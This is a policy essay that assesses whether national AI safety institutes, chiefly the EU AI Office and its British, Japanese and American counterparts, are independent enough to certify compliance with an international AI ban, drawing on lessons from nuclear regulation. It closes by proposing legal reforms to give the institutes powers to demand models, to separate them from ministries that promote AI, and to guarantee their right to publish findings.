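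No law guarantees the Office more money. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendments, the legislators wrote that the Commission "should" give the Office adequate people, money and equipment, including enough permanent experts, subject to the EU's budget procedure. A preamble creates no duty by itself. Article 70, by contrast, obliges member states to equip national authorities properly. The founding decision staffs the Office partly by moving officials within DG CNECT and pays its operating costs from the AI section of the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for spreading digital technology. This gives promoters of AI control over their regulator's budget, which the IAEA says they should not have.

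The Office has help that other institutes lack. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and companies' employees can report suspected breaches confidentially through an online tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. The Hamaoka case suggests that whistleblowers' reports could be as valuable as another twenty testers.

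### The AI Office as a certifier for Europe

The EU is not a state, so the AI Office would not fit neatly into an agreement among states. It could attest that developers on the EU market obey the ban, or that a member state such as France does. The Office would be partly independent of France, because the French government does not appoint its staff or pay their salaries, and could not order it to change a result. No national institute is that independent of its own government.

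But France could keep the Office away from the models that matter most to treaty partners, because EU law leaves national security to each member state. The Office could honestly certify a French company's chatbot and know nothing about a model used by the French army. A rival government might accept the certificate for civilian models and ask for other assurances about the rest.

The Office's founding decision also limits what it can say abroad. The Office must contribute to the EU's international work "in line with Union positions and policies", and its tasks include helping to implement international agreements on AI. These provisions suit a department that carries out policy, but a certifier would sometimes have to tell foreign governments something that the Union would prefer them not to hear.

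### Japan's AI institute and the shadow of NISA

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. METI's minister appoints the agency's head and sets its medium-term goals. METI also housed Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, until Japan moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry in 2012.

The institute does resemble NISA, but it was not founded as a regulator. It writes guidance on how to evaluate AI and coordinates work among ministries, and it has no power to demand a model, inspect a developer or stop a release. NISA could delay a reactor at great cost to its owner, so power companies had every reason to influence it. AI developers don't need the institute's approval, so they gain little by capturing it. Japan has again put safety experts under a ministry that promotes their subject, but that does not show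 that anyone has influenced their work.

If Japan made the institute its certifier, a finding could shut a Japanese developer out of its market abroad, and METI would have a direct interest in that finding. Japan would need to move the institute away from METI first, or it would recreate the conditions that made NISA easy to capture.

### The other institutes at their founding

Most other governments started their institutes in 2024 and 2025, and some of the terms may have changed since. Canada's began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, inside its industry ministry, the department for innovation and economic development. Australia announced its own a year later, inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. India built a network of research institutions under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to expand the country's AI industry. In all three countries,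 the officials who promote AI also oversee the people who look for its dangers.

South Korea and Singapore based their testing bodies in research organizations. South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory that also develops AI. The country's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute, so the Korean body has a firmer legal basis than the British one. The science minister, however, holds the power to investigate companies. Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. University researchers have some academic freedom, but the centre gets part of its funding from a public agency that also develops the digital industry.

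France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security without creating a new legal body. The institute coordinates four existing organizations, including the state's cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, a likely user of AI, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, which promotes AI.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, some of which train AI models. The Cyberspace Administration has the legal power to review public AI services, and it does so separately from the association. China could create a certifier by combining the administration's authority with the association's respected scientists, but the administration is an arm of the state, and the association's name suggests that it also promotes AI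 development.

### The grades

An institute's founding terms show where it sits and what powers it has, but they give little evidence of its conduct. The table therefore grades only the EU's AI Office, because the public record describes its powers and organization in more detail.

| Test | In law | In practice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Not met | Not met | Part of DG CNECT; promotion and safety units under the same management |
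| Legal powers | Partly met | Partly met | Can compel access, recall models and seek fines, but not for military AI; has used requests for information |
| Resources | Not met | Partly met | Money from a programme that promotes AI; about 40 people on the most capable models |
| Competence | Partly met | Not shown | Scientific Panel and right to use outside experts; little public record of its own tests |
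| Freedom of decision | Partly met | Not shown | Can run evaluations, but the Commission decides on recalls and fines |
| Freedom to report | Not met | Not shown | Must follow EU positions abroad; no separate right to publish |
| No conflicting duties | Not met | Not met | Must also speed up AI development and support competitiveness |
| No staff interests | Partly met | Not shown | General EU staff rules; little known about holdings or later jobs |

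The grade for freedom of decision in law is generous because it is based partly on the Commission's independence from national governments, which matters a lot when the certificate concerns a member state. If it were based only on the Office's independence from the Commission, the grade would be "not met". The "not shown" grades are partly due to how new the powers are, and several of these grades could change after a single evaluation that displeased a powerful government.

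### Legal powers and separation

The institutes in Japan, Canada and Australia began with neither power over developers nor real independence from ministries that promote industry. The British and American institutes are in the same position.

Governments probably put AI institutes in the ministries that promote the industry mainly because it is faster. Those ministries usually already have the technical staff and budget to set one up within months, whereas a separate agency needs a law, which takes parliaments years to pass. The arrangement does little harm while the institute only gives advice.

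The shortcut does more harm when the government adds powers, because companies and foreign governments have a reason to lobby whoever controls a body that can recall a product. That is why the EU's AI Office resembles NISA more than Japan's AI institute does, even though METI oversees the Japanese body's host. Like NISA, which licensed reactors under a minister who wanted them built, the AI Office regulates models under commissioners who want Europe to have more of them. The EU has some defences that NISA lacked, such as its courts and whistleblower rules, and its commissioners have few leading European developers to protect. A harsh finding about Mistral, the best-known European developer, would test those defences more than one about OpenAI.

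There may be a trade-off between legal powers and early access, as admirers of the British institute believe. Britain's testers received Mythos within days of its announcement, but the EU's cybersecurity agency was offered access only later, according to Pisonero Hernández, when the AI Office's powers had not yet begun. But the British testers were also better known and more numerous, which may also explain their earlier access, and one model is weak evidence. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access rather than rely on a company's goodwill, though it still needs enough staff to examine what it obtains.

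## Changes that would make an institute pass, and what each costs

Britain's institute has skilled testers but lacks the legal powers of the EU's AI Office, which has few testers. Nuclear regulators have had versions of both problems, so most of the possible remedies have been tried before. A government would probably begin with a law, because without one it can hardly protect an institute's director, budget or right to publish.

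### A law with power to demand models and data

The law would let the institute demand any model under the state's control, so the institute would pass the test of legal powers. This would also help with competence, since testers learn little from a model that the developer has prepared for them.

The Hamaoka fraud showed why the institute needs test data as much as it needs models. An AI law could require developers to log every run of a dangerous-capability test and give the institute the whole log, and could penalise managers who leave runs out. The law should also require the institute to test every model above a certain capability, so that it cannot leave awkward work to the company, as NISA did. Officials would then not have to justify testing a model against its developer's wishes.

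British MPs proposed such a law in detail in *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026 as the first report of a long inquiry. Besides the gaps in access, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the committee found that Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable. It also found that nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims, and that controls are weak on models that companies use internally and on irreversible releases. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it.

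According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants the bill in the next parliamentary session, along with a new regulator. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The rules would apply during development, so they would also cover models a company keeps to itself. A material change to a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A certifier would need that rule too, because a developer can alter a model after it passes.

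### The government's answer so far

The government opposed new powers for most of 2026. In January a minister told parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models through close collaboration with developers, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). In April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still favoured regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

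The closest thing to a reply to the committee's report came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Prime Minister Burnham in parliament. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne said they echoed many of his committee's principles.

None of the four mentions a bill or a regulator. 10 Downing Street said Burnham had "asked" companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards. It also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham, to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. One committee under one minister would therefore handle both promotion and safety, an arrangement that nuclear law is meant to prevent.

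### Should the testers and the regulator be one body?

The Commons committee wants the regulator to be separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The institute would become what the nuclear field calls a technical support organization, an expert body that analyses safety for a regulator but does not make the regulatory decisions.

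Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1, on outside advice, covers this arrangement in paragraphs 4.18 to 4.22. A regulator may set up a dedicated support organization, but it must set clear limits on how far it controls and directs that organization's work. If a state cannot find impartial experts at home, it should look to other states or international organizations. If the only available experts have a conflict of interest, the regulator must monitor its dealings with them and check their advice for bias.

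Until the end of 2024, France had an expert institute, IRSN, that analysed nuclear safety and a separate regulator, ASN, that made the decisions. In 2024 IRSN gave ASN 179 expert opinions, according to ASNR (2025). A law of 21 May 2024 merged the two into a single regulator, ASNR, from 1 January 2025. The Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, counted 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials in the new body.

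Before the merger, the CGT, a trade union, objected that the body that makes a decision should not also control the risk assessment behind it. The CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* points out that other countries recognize this separation, especially in health and environmental work. The worry is that an expert who answers to the decision-maker may soften an awkward conclusion before anyone outside reads it.

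Parliament partly addressed the objection by requiring ASNR to adopt rules on the boundary between expert assessment and decision-making. ASN reports that ASNR adopted them in January 2025, after presenting them to a parliamentary office for science and technology. In its first year ASNR also decided how to publish expert opinions and recruited a scientific director (ASNR (2026)). It is too early to know whether the experts have lost any freedom.

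The merger also took a lot of work. ASN called building a single information system "colossal". ASNR later acknowledged that support departments had to reorganize while their workload rose.

Splitting AI certification between an expert body and a regulator has one clear advantage. If the experts publish their finding and the regulator publishes its decision, foreign governments can compare them, and a minister who wants a lenient result has to press both bodies. The disadvantage is that skilled testers are scarce. In France the regulator had about one official for every three experts. At that ratio, Britain's institute of roughly 100 people would need a regulator of about 30. If those 30 could not judge the institute's findings for themselves, their approval would add delay without providing a second check. Responsibilities can also blur, as they did among Japan's nuclear bodies before Fukushima.

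A country with few experts should probably start with one body and publish the experts' findings separately from the decision. Britain could run two bodies. Either way, the committee's plan would have to change before it could support a certificate. Ministers may reasonably decide which risks British society accepts, but under an international ban they should not decide what counts as "serious" weapons help. The agreement would have to define that, and the institute would have to apply the definition.

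### Leaving the promoting ministry

Moving the institute would let it pass the test of separation from promotion. It could also pass the test of no conflicting duties if its new mandate drops any task of helping the industry. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, also calls for change. The committee wants a single, independent AI oversight body with its own statute and the power to write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

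The US Congress has considered smaller steps, which Transformer described in July 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write the American center into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST, possibly as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move the center out of NIST at once but also keep it within Commerce. Neither bill would give the center the separation it lacks, because Commerce exists to promote growth.

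Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Both would help the testers, but the agreement would also make their parent department a partner of the developers. War would be worse, because the armed forces would use the models and Article 8(2) requires regulators to be separate from users as well as promoters. State has no industry to promote and knows how to deal with foreign governments. But it would also have to defend the United States against any accusation of breaching the ban, so its officials would have reason to edit an admission that the country had done so.

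An independent agency is better than any of these, but it could lose influence because it might wait weeks to meet the head of government. The move could also drive staff away, and it would not be enough by itself, as the capture of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission showed.

The institute should also hand its promotional work to another public body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms that test and audit AI win contracts, in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The Commons committee has similar hopes for exports. An institute with that job would benefit politically when buyers trusted British testing, and publicly admitting that it had missed a dangerous model would hurt sales.

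### Multi-year budgets and fees

An institute would pass the resources test if a law fixed its funding for several years or charged developers a fee. Either change would also support its freedom of decision, because a ministry could no longer cut its budget in response to an unwelcome finding.

A guaranteed sum can still lose value. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has received £17.1 million a year since 2012, which its chair told MPs and peers was equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026)). She and other regulators said they lacked money more than legal powers. They were talking mainly about discrimination and similar harms, where the law already exists, so their evidence does not count against new powers over advanced models. But it suggests that an AI institute's budget should rise with prices and with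 the number of models. The British institute tested a little over one model a month between its opening and January 2026, and a law could increase its funding whenever that rate rose.

Fees would shift the cost to the companies. Five developers sharing a budget of £66 million equally would each pay about £13 million a year. But an institute with five payers may fear losing one, especially if a developer threatens to leave the country. A compulsory levy collected by the tax authority would reduce this risk, because the institute would not have to ask companies for money. American law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still sets the total and the White House still approves the request, so fees do more to spare taxpayers the cost than to make the regulator independent.

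The center in Washington shows how hard it can be to raise the money. The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, more than the British institute receives. But supporters could not put more than $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act, because a House rule sets that ceiling for bills. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with that amount the center could do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

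### Fixed terms for directors

A director with a fixed term, whom the government can dismiss only for misconduct, can report a bad result and keep the job. This fixes the weakest part of the test on freedom of decision and costs almost no money. It might have kept Collin Burns, who led the American center for four days, in his job. The drawback is that a government may be stuck with a poor director for years, so the law should define incapacity and serious mismanagement as grounds for removal and let a court or a parliamentary committee decide whether they apply.

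Christopher Hanson was dismissed from the NRC despite this kind of protection, which shows that the remedy has limits. A treaty could discourage such dismissals by requiring a state to tell its partners within a few days that its certifier's director had left, and why. The partners could then treat the institute's later certificates with caution without waiting three years for a review meeting.

A commission of five people with staggered terms would be harder to intimidate than one director. It would also be slower, and a country with few experts may not find five without ties to developers. A single director with a protected deputy is probably enough for an institute of a hundred people.

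### Staff interests and later jobs

Staff should sell their shares and options in developers, stay out of cases that involve a recent employer, and wait before joining a company they have examined. These rules would let an institute pass the test on staff conflicts of interest, but could make it less competent.

The Commons committee warned that the British institute's access to talent needs protecting, and a long unpaid ban on returning to industry would probably empty the institute. A government could instead pay staff during the waiting period. If 25 of the institute's 100 people left each year and each received the top salary of £145,000 for a year, the bill would be about £3.6 million, between 5% and 6% of the budget. That is a high estimate, since most staff earn less and some would not join a developer. Paying staff for this period might also make recruiting easier, as few jobs end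 with a paid year.

Training researchers in-house, as France's ASNR does, is a longer-term solution than borrowing staff from industry, as Japan has done. ASNR had 100 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in 2025. An AI institute that trained its own testers would depend less on developers after several years, but would still need them at the start.

### A guaranteed right to publish

Under the IAEA's safety principles, regulators should set up ways to inform the public about the safety of facilities and how they are regulated. The IAEA's *Communication and Consultation with Interested Parties by the Regulatory Body* builds on that principle by adding that regulators should also consult people. For a certifier, the equivalent would be a legal right to publish each finding and send it to treaty partners without another department's consent, which would give it freedom to report.

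The clause should let security reviewers remove only technical details, and give them a deadline. If they missed the deadline, the finding would go out without those details. Under such a clause, the White House could only have delayed or shortened the American center's assessments in June 2026.

Companies will also want a say in what is published. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some of those redactions may protect real trade secrets. The institute should give a developer a few days to point out secrets and errors, and it should show readers where it removed something and why.

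When the institute publishes a failed result, the developer may lose customers before it can repair the fault, and if the institute is wrong, an apology will not bring them back. It would help to give the developer a right of reply on the same page and to have a second team repeat any test with a damaging result before publication.

### Outside verification

Most proposals for independent verification would check the developer. Burnham wants experts who might work inside the AI companies. Under the Great American AI Act, the American center would license private auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one but would not have to follow its advice. These measures would give an institute better information and support its competence, but foreign governments also need somebody to check the institute itself.

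An institute could let testers from another country repeat some of its tests. Suppose State A's institute has passed 30 models and three of the passes are false. A foreign team that repeats the tests on eight of the 30, picked at random, has about a 62% chance of including at least one false pass. A director who knew this would be more careful about signing passes. Repeating the tests is fairly practical because several national institutes already use the same British testing software.

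The calculation assumes that the visitors are as good as the hosts and that all the dangerous models are among the 30. A state could hide a model by leaving it off the list, and nuclear safeguards have the same weakness. The visitors would need access to unreleased models from companies that compete with firms in their own country. The tests could run on computers in the host state, with foreign experts choosing the models and watching the results, so that no copy leaves the building. State A would probably accept visitors from a neutral country without a large developer more readily than Chinese or American ones.

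Outside verification is the only remedy here that still works if State A's government wants to cheat, because every other one relies on a law that government can change. It does not by itself repair any of the domestic guarantees.

### Would powers and independence do more harm than good?

Companies' own statements weaken the argument that legal powers would end the British institute's friendly access to models. Burnham told Byrne that people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation in a November essay, including testing, audits and independent evaluators (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). A company that has asked parliament to give testers a role could hardly refuse all contact with them, though it could still resist a particular demand, especially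 one that could put its own country in breach of a treaty.

Power companies kept talking to NISA even though it could license reactors, and they ended up capturing it. An AI institute with legal powers would probably have more contact with developers, and it would need to keep them from influencing its decisions. That is a strong reason to pass the rules on separation and staff interests together with the powers.

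Under the Commons committee's division of labour, elected ministers would still decide what to do about a risk, which answers most of the objection that an independent institute would be accountable to nobody. A government could keep a failed model on sale if it published a written order to do so. Voters and treaty partners would then see the disagreement, which Japan's habit of consensus among its licensing bodies never allowed.

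Delay is the most serious objection, because a useful model might wait for months while a cautious institute repeats its tests. A statutory time limit would help. It might be 30 days from the day the institute receives the full model and the complete test log, so that late delivery by the developer does not shorten the review. After 30 days the developer could release the model, and the institute could continue testing and report later. This would let some dangerous models through when the institute is short of staff. However, a missed deadline should not count as permission to release a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it.

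### The smallest set of changes for one institute

State C has one large AI developer and a testing institute of 80 people. The institute has good testers and adequate funding, and its staff have sold their shares. It fails on powers because developers lend it models voluntarily, on separation because it is a directorate of the industry ministry, and on publication because the ministry's press office clears its reports.

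State C needs a single law with five clauses, because fixing these problems one at a time would not work. If the institute only gained new powers, it would learn more, but the ministry could suppress the additional findings. A separate institute without powers would depend on the developer to lend it models. The developer could stop lending them, and would have a reason to if the institute had a right to publish.

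| Clause | Test it repairs | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute may demand any model, civilian or military, with the complete test log, and may inspect without notice | Legal powers | The developer chooses what the testers see |
| The institute may halt a model for 60 days; only the cabinet may lift the halt, in a published order | Legal powers | The model stays in use after it fails |
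| The institute becomes a separate legal body, and no minister may instruct it on tests or findings | Separation from promotion | The industry ministry decides what to test |
| Parliament appoints the director for a single six-year term and votes the budget that the institute requests | Separation from promotion | The ministry keeps control through jobs and money |
| Each result goes to the public and treaty partners within 14 days, without working recipes | Freedom to report | Bad results stay in the ministry |

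The institute can stay in the same building. It does not need to charge developers fees as long as parliament funds it, and it can add waiting periods for departing staff later. A separate regulator can also wait, since the institute has the power to halt a model itself. The new body will need its own lawyers, payroll and security office, perhaps ten people in addition to the present 80.

Suppose the developer plans to release a model in six weeks. Under the old arrangement, it lends the institute a version with strong safeguards in the fifth week. The testers find a problem, the ministry asks for further consultation, and the developer releases the model. Under the new law, the institute demands the model on day 1. The log arrives on day 5 and shows 40 runs of a chemical weapons test, but the developer's safety report listed only 12. On day 20 the testers conclude that the model gives a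 novice serious help with chemical weapons, and the institute halts the release the next day. By day 34 the other governments have the result. The cabinet can still lift the halt, but its order will be public.

If the law passed, State C's institute would meet, in law, the three tests it failed. Its grades for practice would change to "not shown" and stay there until it had used its powers against someone who objected. The army would probably oppose the word "military" in the first clause. If parliament removed it, the grade for legal powers would fall to "partly met", and the institute could certify only State C's civilian models.
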